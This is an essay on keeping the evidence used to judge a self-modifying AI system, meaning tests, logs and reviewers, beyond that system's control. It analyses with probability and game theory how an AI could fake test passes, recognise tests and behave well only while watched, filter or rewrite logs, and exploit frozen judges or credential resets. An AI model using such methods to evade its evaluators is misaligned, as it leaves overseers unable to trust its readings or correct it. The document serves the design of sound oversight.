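# Keeping evidence about a self-modifying AI system outside that system's control

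## Self-modifying systems and the evidence used to judge them

A self-modifying AI system can change parts of itself that govern how it later behaves or learns. Those parts may be the weights of a neural network, the standing instructions that a language model receives before each task, a store of memories, or the program code that connects the model to files and tools. Engineers write each update to ordinary software, but a self-modifying system proposes its own updates and, in many current designs, also tests them.

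When an AI system modifies itself, someone still has to decide whether to accept the update and whether to deploy the new version. They base these decisions on evidence such as test scores, activity logs and reviewers' reports. A system that can rewrite its own code may be able to rewrite the tests and logs too, so several research groups have proposed keeping some of the evidence outside its control.

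### What a system can change about itself

Recursive self-improvement is self-modification in which the system also revises the process that produces its later improvements. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes it as an AI system creating a better AI system, which creates a better one in turn. Conitzer found that people who use the term disagree about what it covers. At an event held by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, his working group asked whether it applies when people still do some of the steps, or when they only supply hardware and approve proposals. Conitzer thinks the first kind of process already exists.

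Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, draw the line more tightly. They separate the policy $h$, which carries out the tasks, from the inductive bias $B$, the set of choices that govern how the system learns a policy (which data to train on, for example). An update function $U$ revises $B$. One cycle then has two steps:

$$h_{t+1} = A_{B_t}(h_t, E_{t+1})$$

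$$(B_{t+1}, U_{t+1}) = U_t(B_t, h_{t+1}, F_{t+1})$$

Here $A$ is the learning process, $E$ is new experience, and $F$ is feedback on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement. In the first step, the system learns a new policy under its current bias. In the second, the update function produces a new bias and a new update function for the next cycle. An agent that adds "run the tests before submitting" to its own instructions changes only $h$. If it changes its rule for picking training examples, it changes $B$. The agent meets the definition of recursive self-improvement only if it also rewrites the procedure for revising such rules and then uses the rewritten procedure.

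Changing the weights means further training, sometimes on data the system itself generated. Much of the work from 2026 leaves the weights unchanged and edits the harness, the software around a model that assembles its instructions, runs its commands, manages its memory and checks its work. Within the harness, a system may rewrite its prompts, alter what it stores and recalls, build new tools or change its stopping conditions. It may also revise the update rule, $U$ in the equations. Finally, it may change the evaluator, the test, program, model or person that turns observations of the system into a judgement of it.

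Definitions of self-modifying systems differ on whether a system can change its own evaluator. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, include the evaluator among the things a system may be able to modify. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, exclude it. Under their definition, a candidate version may revise its internal critics and provisional checks, but not the final assessment or the records that determine the result. Engineers still have to enforce that exclusion in a running system. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), summarises an argument that controls inside the agent's runtime cannot do this, because whatever influences the agent can also reach those controls. Self-modification can also undermine mathematical guarantees. According to *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*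 (2026), the standard results for learning systems assume that something, such as the stream of tasks, the evaluator or the library of components, stays fixed independently of the learner.

### The improvement cycle

Pu and colleagues divide a cycle into four stages. In diagnosis, the system looks for a weakness in its behaviour or in how it learns. It then proposes one or more changes. Evaluation compares these changes with the acceptance criteria, and implementation builds the accepted ones into the successor. In the recursive case, the system applies the same four stages to its update function.

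Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, ran a cycle of this kind on 60 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real faults in Python projects. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model with frozen weights, did the tasks, and a second model proposed changes to Flash's 142-line harness. The system as a whole therefore modified itself, although Flash did not. With the starting harness, Flash solved 2 of the 40 tasks reserved for the final test. Most runs used up their twelve turns re-reading large files, and the rest stopped without changing anything.

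The second model proposed four edits, one for each module of the harness, and an automatic acceptance check passed three of them. One summarised old output. Another showed files a portion at a time, shortened long command output and stopped the agent from finishing when it had changed nothing. The third stopped the agent from finishing until its code compiled and a test run succeeded. The fourth edit raised the limit from 12 turns to 18. It improved the score on the development tasks, but the check rejected it because the score on a separate set of validation tasks fell and the running cost exceeded a preset cap. The resulting harness solved 16 of the 40 final tasks. In a comparison run, the optimiser rewrote the whole harness at once without this check, and that version solved 17, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few tasks. On this model, the checked procedure was no more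 accurate, but it used about 47,000 tokens (units of text) per task, compared with about 452,000 for the unchecked version.

An automatic acceptance check of this sort is called a gate. It may be a suite of regression tests, a trained scoring model or an automated reviewer. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats an agent that proposes changes and a gate that decides whether to accept them as the common pattern in current systems. Some designs also involve people at chosen points. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own harness and runs code it wrote. A fixed core program scores the agent's solutions in a separate sandbox and holds back any self-modification for review if its gain looks anomalously large. Except in autonomous mode, any new evaluator the agent proposes stays inactive until a human approves it.

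It is harder to judge from outside how far the large laboratories have gone. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, gave an AI system a single prompt asking it to train as large a language model as it could, and it did. The new model was weak. He reads the trial mostly as a sign that the system can carry out many of the necessary steps, rather than as evidence that it can find radically new ideas.

The laboratories' self-reported figures suggest that AI contributes much more to building AI. Anthropic's June 2026 essay "When AI builds itself" credits the company's model Claude with over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads", under human supervision, 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI announced the same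 month, in "Research acceleration", that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings behind its 26 per cent figure, which therefore rests partly on the judgement of the models whose contribution it measures.

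### From a fact to a decision

Wei and colleagues call the process of change "self-evolution" and reserve "self-improvement" for a gain that someone has established by comparison. A claim of self-improvement therefore requires evidence, and the quality of the claim depends on how that evidence reached the person making it.

An evidence channel is the route from a fact about the system to someone who uses it to make a decision. The route includes a sensor or test that responds to the fact, the transmission of the result, a record, and an interpretation. The channel's output is a reading, such as a pass, a score or a log entry. The parts that turn the fact into the reading are the channel's mechanism.

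A company might run a coding agent that proposes changes to its own code, and judge each proposal using a test suite, an activity log and a human reviewer. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which an agent writes a security patch that a human reviewer must approve.

| Part of the channel | Test suite | Activity log | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
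| Fact | Whether the new version works correctly | What the agent did while preparing the change | Whether the change is acceptable |
| Sensor or test | Test programs run the new version | Logging code notes each command | The reviewer reads the changed lines |
| Transmission | A script sends the results to a build server | Entries pass to a log store | A review tool displays the change and a summary |
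| Record | Results file | Stored log | Comments and an approval |
| Interpretation | A rule to merge only if every test passes | An analyst or monitoring program looks for forbidden actions | A manager treats the approval as permission to release |

Tampering means changing the mechanism or its inputs so that the reading no longer tracks the fact. It can happen at any point below the first row. The agent might weaken a test, alter the script that sends the results, or loosen the rule for merging.

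The columns also partly depend on one another. A reviewer will usually consult the test results, and perhaps the agent's own summary of the change. If those are wrong, her approval may repeat the error, and the company will count one piece of evidence as two. Dykstra describes the extreme case, in which a single agent writes the patch, generates the tests, summarises the results and certifies that they suffice. He calls this "self-attestation". He proposes decoupling the evidence from the work, so that the process that proposes a change does not also control the approval policy, the logging configuration or the test oracle, which is the source of the right answers.

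### The principle and its contested terms

The principle can now be put in one sentence:

However capable a self-modifying system becomes, at least one consequential channel of evidence about it must remain external, and the system must not have the authority to modify that channel.

The principle that a self-modifying system should not control the evidence used to judge it appears to have no single published source in this form. Shah and Kathrotia come closest, with what they call a single architectural invariant: a harness that can change must never control its own permission boundaries, the harness that grades it, or its audit logs. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots, holds that no changeable component should both propose and judge a change. It allows the evaluator itself to evolve, as long as the evaluator is backed by a test of success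 that the candidate cannot rewrite. *Layered Mutability* (2026) leaves open the related question of whether agents should have to justify updates with evidence that comes through the world rather than from themselves.

The general statement draws on these proposals and on three bodies of work: studies of tampering, research on verification, and results on self-reference, which concern systems that can anticipate how they will be judged. In the verification research, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) examines when a gate can allow useful changes while still blocking dangerous ones. Four terms in the general statement are open to dispute.

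Requiring at least one independent channel is a weaker demand than that of Shah and Kathrotia, who want permissions, grading and logs all protected together. It is easier to meet, but a company could satisfy it and learn very little. If the coding agent cannot touch the test suite but can edit its log, the company will know whether the new version fixes bugs but not whether the agent copied a password along the way. Dykstra thinks imperfect independence is still useful, and that separation should be stronger for more consequential actions. That seems a better practical guide than counting channels, though it gives up the clear minimum that the principle is meant to supply.

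A channel is consequential if its reading can change a decision about the system, such as whether to accept an update or to deploy. The validation score in Shah and Kathrotia's experiment was consequential because it helped stop the edit to the turn limit. A log that nobody opens is not consequential, and human approval may not be either. Dykstra points out that a reviewer who receives an opaque recommendation and an approval button, without the evidence or the authority to refuse, cannot provide accountability just by being there. A consequential channel therefore also requires someone in the organisation who is prepared to act on a bad reading.

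Authority to modify is permission, granted directly or by delegation, and is separate from ability. The coding agent may have permission to edit the test folder and never use it, or it may lack permission and get in through a fault in the sandbox. Permissions can also grow from one version to the next, which is why Shah and Kathrotia forbid any self-edit that gives a harness wider access to files, networks or other programs than its parent had. Dykstra adds that accountable people, not the agent, must write the delegation policy in advance, and that the agent works within it. *Infinity Machine* describes one practical barrier to unpermitted edits, in which the core program rejects any edit that changes even one byte of its own files. Whether such barriers hold against a much more capable system is an empirical question.

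"External" is the hardest of the four. The principle needs it to mean that the system can affect the reading only by changing the fact that the channel measures. Engineers tend to understand it as a location, such as read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, but a separate location does not guarantee this causal independence. Suppose the coding agent's test suite sits on a locked server, and the agent has worked out which inputs the tests use. It can then write code that handles those inputs and fails on others, so every test passes without the agent touching any file on the server.

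## Why evidence loses its value when the system controls it

In that example the agent leaves the test server alone, yet its passes no longer depend on whether its code works. The main argument for the principle starts from this loss of dependence:

1. To decide whether to deploy a system, a company needs evidence that helps it tell a safe system from an unsafe one.
2. A reading helps only if it is likelier to come from one of them than from the other.
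3. An unsafe system that can set a reading can produce the one a safe system would produce, which removes the difference.
4. If the system can set the readings of every channel the company uses, none of them helps the company decide.

The company therefore needs at least one channel whose reading the system cannot set. Step 2 follows from probability theory. Step 3 is easier to challenge, because an unsafe system may fake badly or have no reason to fake. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes how, when a model has both the skill and a reason to fake, a high evaluation score is consistent with both genuine and pretended alignment.

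### What a pass means when the system can fake it

Bayes' rule gives the odds that a system is unsafe ($U$) rather than safe ($S$) after a reading $r$:

$$\frac{P(U \mid r)}{P(S \mid r)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(r \mid U)}{P(r \mid S)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the reading leaves the odds where they were.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new version is unsafe, and its test passes 95 per cent of safe systems and 10 per cent of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, 760 safe ones and 20 unsafe ones would pass. A pass therefore lowers the chance that the version is unsafe from 20 per cent to about 2.6 per cent (20 in 780).

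Now suppose unsafe systems can turn half of their failures into passes. Of the 200 unsafe systems, 110 now pass, and a system that passes has about a 12.6 per cent chance of being unsafe. If they can turn every failure into a pass, that chance rises to about 20.8 per cent, slightly above the 20 per cent before the test. A pass is then weak evidence that a system is unsafe, because 40 safe systems still fail and no unsafe system does.

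Running more tests of the same kind does not solve this. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant with even odds of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code on a fixed 1 per cent of inputs, 1,000 clean results would cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if it can recognise the tests, it can write secure code in all of them and insecure code after release, so clean results leave the odds even. If a misaligned assistant cannot tell a test from real use, the tests regain much of their value. In the simplest version of the paper's model, its best policy is then to write insecure code about once in 1,000 inputs. This gives it a 37 per cent chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it introduces about ten vulnerabilities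 in 10,000 uses.

Statisticians found an extreme case of the same problem in forecasting. A common test of forecasters checks calibration, for example whether it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) explains that someone who knows nothing about the process that produces the data can pass this test by choosing forecasts strategically, if they know which test to expect.

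### When a channel is consequential

Decision theory measures how consequential a channel is by the value of information: how much better the decision-maker expects to do by choosing after the reading than by choosing without it. For readings $r$, actions $a$ and payoffs $u$,

$$V = \sum_r P(r)\,\max_a E[u(a) \mid r] \;-\; \max_a E[u(a)]$$

A channel is consequential if $V$ is above zero. Suppose the company gains 1 by deploying a safe system, loses 10 by deploying an unsafe one, and gets nothing by holding back. Without a test, the expected payoff of deploying is $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 10 = -1.2$, so the company holds back. If no system fakes its result and the company deploys only after a pass, the expected payoff is $0.76 \times 1 - 0.02 \times 10 = 0.56$, which is the value of the test. If unsafe systems can fake a pass in a share $f$ of the cases they would otherwise fail, the expected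 payoff of deploying after a pass falls to $0.56 - 1.8f$.

| Share of failures faked | Chance of "unsafe" after a pass | Chance of "unsafe" after a failure | Expected payoff from deploying after every pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 81.8% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 7.9% | 77.1% | 0.11 |
| 31% | 9.1% | 75.6% | 0 |
| 50% | 12.6% | 69.2% | −0.34 |
| 90% | 19.3% | 31.0% | −1.06 |
| 100% | 20.8% | 0% | −1.24 |

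The test becomes worthless once unsafe systems can turn about 31 per cent of their failures into passes. A pass at that point still halves the chance that the system is unsafe. But with these payoffs the company should deploy only if that chance is below 1 in 11, or 9.1 per cent, and a pass no longer brings it below that threshold. The company should therefore make the same decision whether the system passes or fails.

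The negative figures apply only if the company does not know about the faking. If it knew, it could ignore the test, hold back and get zero. So a channel the company wrongly trusts is worse than no channel.

The company could also make the test harder. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) summarises a result by Perez-Richet and Skreta, who studied an approval test whose inputs the applicant can falsify with some effort. The best design sets the pass mark above the true standard, so that even qualified applicants must exert some effort to pass. This relies on falsification being difficult. If an unsafe system can fake a high mark as easily as a low one, raising the pass mark mainly fails more of the safe systems.

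Even an accurate reading is worth nothing if no decision depends on it, just like a log that nobody opens. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to specify which decisions depend on a test before they build it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluation has value only through a repair that depends on it. In the deployment it examines, findings arrived every two weeks, but the firm changed the production system only three times in five months. That suggests the firm lacked repair capacity more than information, although the paper notes that a policy of bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern.

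### Control without lying

A system that can choose what people see can weaken a channel of evidence without falsifying anything in it. LessWrong's *Filtered evidence* defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates the problem with a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. Yudkowsky asks how likely it is that the coin favours heads.

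The answer depends on how the speaker chose what to report. If she decided in advance to report those three flips whatever they showed, the chance is 89 per cent. If she reports every head she sees, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is about 6 per cent. If she picks any three heads and leaves out the rest, the chance is about 59 per cent, because either coin will usually produce at least three heads. Yudkowsky concludes that a listener should update both on a statement's content and on the fact that a speaker with a particular selection rule made it. Before the company could conclude much from a clean activity log, it would need to know whether the coding agent chose which entries to keep.

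The preceding essay in the series, *The Bottom Line*, explains this in terms of cause and effect. It compares an honest investigator, who examines two boxes and writes down how likely each is to hold a diamond, with an advocate hired by whichever box's owner bids more. The investigator's conclusion depends on signs connected with the contents of the boxes, while the advocate's depends on who paid more and is therefore evidence only of that.

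dkl9 (2023) replies in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that it is hard to make a convincing case for many false claims, so a convincing case is still some evidence. In the table, with half the failures faked as passes, a pass still lowers the chance of "unsafe" from 20 to 12.6 per cent. But the strength of that evidence depends on how badly the system fakes, and a company can rely on it only if it can judge the system's skill. A weak case from a skilled advocate may even count against the claim. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* uses a statistical model to show that a listener who allows for selection can rationally move away from the conclusion an argument supports. If an agent that can choose its best logs produces only mediocre ones, the company should become more worried.

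An interested party can also influence a decision by choosing the test, without altering its result. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) describes a prosecutor who designs an investigation and must report the outcome honestly to a judge. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict 30 per cent. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 per cent of defendants, half of whom are innocent. Although she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, she decides correctly only 70 per cent of the time, as often as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

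A system that could design its own test could use the same method on the company. It would choose a test that passes every safe system and 40 per cent of unsafe ones. The company would then deploy 88 per cent of the time, with an expected payoff of zero. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender commits to the test in advance and cannot distort the result, which they call a strong assumption. They show that without this commitment the sender can gain no more from communicating than with it, and may gain less, because the receiver has more reason to doubt the message. This limits how often a tampering system can persuade a well-informed company to deploy, but it does not give the company better evidence.

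*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies reports that an interested party controls only some of the time. In one example, a national leader wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. With some probability the bank resists her pressure and reports as announced; otherwise she picks the message herself. When the bank is fully independent, she commissions a blurred report, and the firm expects a profit of 1/4, the same as with no report. When the bank is independent only two-thirds of the time, the firm would distrust a blurred report, so she commissions a fully revealing one and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. Below two-thirds, even a fully revealing report fails to persuade the firm to make a large investment, and she does best by conveying nothing.

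A little suspicion can therefore improve the evidence when the interested party designs the test. If the company designs its own test, it does not need that pressure. The drop below two-thirds is then the more relevant warning, because it shows that a channel can stop being useful quite suddenly as control over it grows.

### Why bad news keeps more of its meaning

In the table, passes lose their value as evidence at much lower rates of faking than failures do. When unsafe systems disguise half of their failures as passes, a pass is only about 1.7 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, but a failure is still nine times as likely from an unsafe one. A system trying to get deployed has no reason to fake a failure, so the failures that remain are mostly real.

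Kamenica and Gentzkow prove a stronger version for a sender who designs the test that best serves its own ends. When the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain it is right. In their courtroom example, the judge never acquits a guilty defendant, and when she convicts, she is indifferent between the two verdicts. Wolitzky (2024) similarly says in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that it seems natural that senders who want to seem better than they are can credibly "confess" to being of the worst type.

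The value of the surviving failures depends on what the company would do without the test. If an unsafe deployment causes a loss of 10, the company would hold back anyway, so a failure changes nothing. If the loss is only 2, the company would deploy by default, and only a failure could stop it. The test then keeps some value until unsafe systems can fake about 89 per cent of their failures. Channels that the system partly controls are therefore better for triggering a halt than for justifying a release.

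Which result counts as bad news depends on the system's goal. A model that expects restrictions if it seems too capable will try to score low, so a high score from it is credible. Kovařík and colleagues note that a test still sets a lower bound on a strategic model's capability even if the model can recognise the test, because the model cannot display a skill it lacks, but the test sets no upper bound. Failure would also be evidence of safety if every unsafe system could always fake a pass, since only safe systems would then fail. But a company that deployed systems because they failed would give unsafe systems a reason to fail on purpose.

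### Why many controlled channels do not replace an uncontrolled one

A company might hope to make up for weak channels of evidence by using many of them. This works if the system's success at faking one is independent of its success at faking the others. Suppose an unsafe system has an independent 50 per cent chance of faking a pass on each of ten tests. If a system passes all ten, there is about a 0.1 per cent chance that it is unsafe.

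However, a system's ability to fake one test is rarely independent of its ability to fake others. An agent that finds a way into the build server can probably change every result stored there. Suppose that half of all unsafe systems can fake every test and the other half can fake none. After one pass, there is still a 12.6 per cent chance that the system is unsafe. After ten passes, the chance rises to about 17.3 per cent, because safe systems occasionally fail one of the ten tests and systems that can fake the results never do. Even if every safe system passed and every unsafe system that could not fake results failed, the chance would still be 11.1 per cent however many tests the company ran, which is above the 9.1 per cent limit for deployment.

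If a system has passed ten tests that it controls, a pass on one test that it cannot influence, with the original error rates, lowers the chance of "unsafe" from 17.3 to about 2.2 per cent. This is why at least one channel should be external. Another controlled channel that certifies the others cannot replace it, because the system can set that reading too.

Kovařík and colleagues found a different reason why extra tests can add nothing. In one of their models, an AI usually cannot tell whether it is being tested or deployed, but it sometimes sees a sign that could appear only in deployment. If such signs are common enough, its best strategy is to behave well until it sees one. An AI that does this passes any number of tests and can still do harm once deployed.

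More intensive testing can even reduce what the company learns. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, model an employer who keeps a worker on probation and chooses how fast passes and failures can arrive. A bad worker can pay to behave like a good one. Let $\lambda_G$ be the rate at which a worker who makes the effort passes, $\lambda_B$ the rate at which one who does not make it fails, $H$ and $F$ the worker's payoffs from being hired and fired, and $V_B$ what a bad worker currently expects from staying on probation. Imitation does not pay as long as its cost $c$ is at least as large as its benefit:

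$$\lambda_G(H - V_B) + \lambda_B(V_B - F) \le c$$

The left side grows with the intensity of testing. Past a limit that Cetemen and Dilmé call an information budget, the bad worker imitates the good one and the tests no longer distinguish them. If imitation is easy and probation is expensive, the employer learns too little to justify testing and decides at once. An AI system that can behave well on demand with almost no effort would leave its evaluators with an information budget close to zero.

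Courts use another method and hear from opposed parties. In theory, as Yudkowsky describes it, either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present each piece of evidence. He rates two opposed advocates as almost as good as one honest investigator when the question has exactly two sides, but warns that real questions often have more. Wolitzky models the method formally with two informed senders. If both dislike some action that the receiver could reasonably take when their reports conflict, honest reporting by both is an equilibrium, because neither gains by lying alone. This protects the receiver against one liar but not against two that lie together. A company could use rival AI systems to check each other this way, but doing so adds nothing if the system under test controls its rivals, or if they all aim to get the same false conclusion accepted.

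Kamenica and Gentzkow mention that an unexpected witness would break a prosecutor's control. The prosecutor's advantage depends on deciding what evidence comes into existence, and he did not arrange for this witness. An external channel similarly gives the company regular evidence that the system did not arrange. Someone must also keep the system from gaining control of that channel later. Gong and colleagues therefore hold that when an update would change the evaluator or the update procedure, the power to approve it must stay with an authority that the update cannot modify or replace.

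### If the system and the company want the same thing

A report that the system controls may still be useful. People rely every day on colleagues who could mislead them but don't. If a system's goals match those of its evaluators, its control over the evidence might do no harm.

A well-known result in economics underlies this objection. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who must act on it. The sender can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. In the model, the sender reports only which of several ranges the fact lies in, and communication is more informative when the two parties' preferences are more similar.

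This example applies Wolitzky's notes to a release decision. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 measures how ready a system is for release, with every value equally likely. The system's goal is for the company to act as if the number were higher by some bias $b$. With no bias, the system can credibly report the exact number. With a bias of 0.02, it can credibly report only which of up to five ranges the number falls in. With a bias of 0.1, it can report only whether the number is above or below 0.3. With a bias of 0.25 or more, it can convey nothing about the number.

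Shared interests make honest communication possible but don't guarantee it. Wolitzky notes that every cheap-talk game also has an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's setting, where the sender designs the test, closer alignment between the sender's and receiver's preferences can even reduce how much information the sender reveals.

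The larger difficulty is that the receiver in these models knows how far the sender's interests differ from her own, whereas a company testing for misalignment is trying to find that out. A safe system will truthfully report that it is safe, and an unsafe one will make the same report, so the chance of "unsafe" stays at 20 per cent. Sobel and Crawford's sender also knows the fact in question, but even a well-intentioned AI system may be wrong about how it will behave in conditions it has never encountered.

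The objection is right about a narrower class of questions. Once outside evidence has made it likely that a system shares the company's aims, the system's own reports become useful on many other questions, such as which parts of a patch it is unsure about or which tests it thinks are missing. A company that had used an honest test to bring the chance of "unsafe" down to 2.6 per cent could reasonably act on such reports when the stakes are modest. The reports deserve about as much trust as the outside evidence justifies placing in the system.

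## What it means for a channel to be external

Evidence about a coding agent has to depend on what the agent does, even when it comes from a channel the agent cannot control. If a test gave the same score whatever code the agent wrote, the agent could not manipulate it, but the company using the agent would learn nothing from it. A usable definition of "external" therefore has to distinguish the influence a system should have over a reading from the influence it should not have.

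### Four senses of "outside the system's control"

An engineer who describes a test, log or reviewer as outside a system's control may mean any of four things:

- It is somewhere else, such as on another server.
- The rules forbid the system to change it.
- The system could not change it even if it tried.
- Nothing the system does affects its reading.

Location is a poor guide to whether a channel is external, though it is the easiest criterion to check. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a non-peer-reviewed preprint from a security company, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) sort the parts of an automated system into trust domains. Parts share a domain if one party controls their administration, updates or keys. Two servers on different continents therefore form one domain if the same administrator can update both. Parts of a single device can belong to different domains if separate parties control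 their code, keys and updates.

Permission to alter a channel is separate from the ability to alter it, and ability comes closer to what the principle requires. But a system can often set a channel's reading without changing any part of the channel. Wu and colleagues describe a check that nobody can alter but that accepts facts manufactured by the party it is supposed to restrain. The remaining sense of "external", freedom from the system's causal influence, needs an exception because, taken literally, it excludes every informative channel.

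### The path through the fact

A system should be able to change an external channel's reading only by changing what the channel measures. If the channel is a thermometer measuring room temperature, the system may turn on the heating but should not be able to hold a match to the bulb, which would raise the reading without warming the room. Likewise, a coding agent should be able to raise its test score only by writing better code.

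A causal graph makes this precise. Its arrows run from causes to effects:

$$\text{choices} \to \text{fact} \to \text{reading} \to \text{decision} \qquad\qquad \text{mechanism} \to \text{reading}$$

A channel is causally external if it meets two conditions:

1. No path leads from the system's choices to the mechanism.
2. No path leads from the system's choices to the reading, except through the fact.

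An agent violates condition 1 if it edits a test. It violates condition 2 if it gives the test suite a clean copy of the program and ships a different one, even though every test works as intended.

*Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) makes a similar distinction in work on artificial life. It writes a causal relation as $b := F(a)$, where the mechanism $F$ carries the cause $a$ to the effect $b$. A change in $b$ can come from a change in $a$, which the paper calls a variable-level cause, or from a change in $F$, which it calls a structure-level cause. In an external channel, the system can affect the reading $b$ only by changing $a$.

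Condition 2 suggests a practical check. Let $f(a)$ be the fact that results from choice $a$, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of choices the system has. Any two choices that produce the same fact should produce each reading $r$ with the same probability:

$$f(a) = f(a') \;\Rightarrow\; P(r \mid do(a)) = P(r \mid do(a')) \quad \text{for all } a, a' \in \mathcal{A}$$

The notation $do(a)$ means that someone sets the choice to $a$ and observes the result. An evaluator could take one insecure program, have the agent present it in twenty different ways, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the presentation affects the verdict independently of the program itself.

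This check cannot replace condition 1. Suppose a system has only two options: write secure code and leave the test alone, or write insecure code and disable the test. The two options produce different facts, so the check has nothing to compare and finds no fault. The test is still useless, because the system disables it whenever it writes insecure code.

Both conditions also depend on which fact the company has in mind, so a claim that a channel is external is incomplete unless it names the fact. Take the agent that worked out which inputs a locked test suite uses and wrote code that handles only those. The suite is external for the fact "the program gives the right output on these 200 inputs", because the agent can pass only by making that true. It is not external for "the program works", which is the fact the company cares about, because the agent can pass without making that true.

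If the company halves its testing after ten clean results, the system's earlier behaviour affects the mechanism of later tests through the company's decision. This does no harm for any single decision, as long as the company settled the mechanism before the system acted. Over many cycles, however, a system could behave well until it earns lighter testing. The company can prevent this by fixing the testing schedule in advance, but it must then test reliable systems as heavily as new ones.

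### Six cases

The four senses disagree about ordinary arrangements. In the table, the last column applies the two causal conditions.

| Channel | Located elsewhere? | Forbidden to the system? | Beyond its ability to alter? | Affected only through the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote log for which the system holds credentials | Yes | Yes, if the rules ban deletion | No | No |
| Write-once recorder on the system's own circuit board | No | Yes | Yes | Yes if a separate sensor feeds it; no if the system writes the entries |
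| Distant reviewer who reads only the system's summaries | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frozen judge trained on the same data as the system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the system can choose outputs that the judge gets wrong |
| Rules of a self-play game | No | Yes | Yes | Yes for who won; no for how strong the player is |
| Test that the system can recognise as a test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for behaviour in the test; no for behaviour after release |

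All six cases have a rule against interference, so whether the system is permitted to interfere does not distinguish a good channel from a bad one. Judging channels by their location would wrongly rank the remote log above the recorder.

The company gave the agent credentials for the remote log so that it could add entries. The same credentials let it delete entries, though the rules forbid this. Credentials that allow only additions would stop the agent from changing or deleting past entries, but it could still run one command and log another. The channel becomes external only when something other than the agent, such as the machine that executes the commands, writes the entries.

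The recorder may be the best of the six even though it sits a few centimetres from the system's processor. If it takes its input from a sensor on a robot's motor, the robot can change the record only by moving the motor. But if the robot's software writes the entries, the recorder will permanently preserve any false ones, because write-once storage prevents later changes to an entry and doesn't ensure that it was true when written.

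A remote reviewer may be careful and incorruptible, and the system cannot sign on her behalf. But if she sees only text that the system chose, it can change her verdict by changing the text without changing its conduct. Letting her open the changed files means her verdict can also depend on what the system actually changed. The system's summary can still influence her, because she may check only the parts it mentions.

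A frozen judge is a model whose weights no longer change. The system can't influence those weights, but it may be able to influence the verdict if it can find faulty outputs that the judge reliably approves. Whether the judge counts as external therefore depends on what information the system has and what it can try. Training data shared by the judge and the system creates a separate problem, statistical dependence, which can make the verdicts unreliable even if the system never tries to exploit them.

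In self-play, a program improves by playing games against itself. The rules often run in the same program as the player, but the player can win only by making legal moves. The rules are therefore external when the question is who won a particular game. However, the system controls both players, so it can change who wins without getting better at the game. Measuring its strength requires an opponent it does not control, such as an old version kept as a fixed reference.

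Kovařík and colleagues modelled the recognisable test, in which an assistant writes secure code whenever it detects a test. The test is an external and accurate channel for how the assistant behaves under test. It fails condition 2 for how the assistant behaves after release, because the assistant can choose its test behaviour separately from its later behaviour. If the assistant cannot tell the two situations apart, it cannot make separate choices, and the test becomes external for behaviour after release, which is what the company cares about.

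### Authority as against ability

Under the principle, the system has no authority to modify a channel, where "authority" means permission. Wu and colleagues use the word in almost the opposite sense, to mean any power that changes what can happen, legitimate or not. That sense suits their question of who could actually bring about an action such as a payment.

An agent can gain an ability that nobody permitted even if its sandbox has no faults. Wu and colleagues analyse a payment that needs two of three approvers. If one service can reset the credentials of all three, whoever runs that service can supply both required approvals alone. An agent that routinely handles password resets could have this power without anyone having decided to grant it. Their method therefore counts powers to update, recover, override and disable as well as everyday powers.

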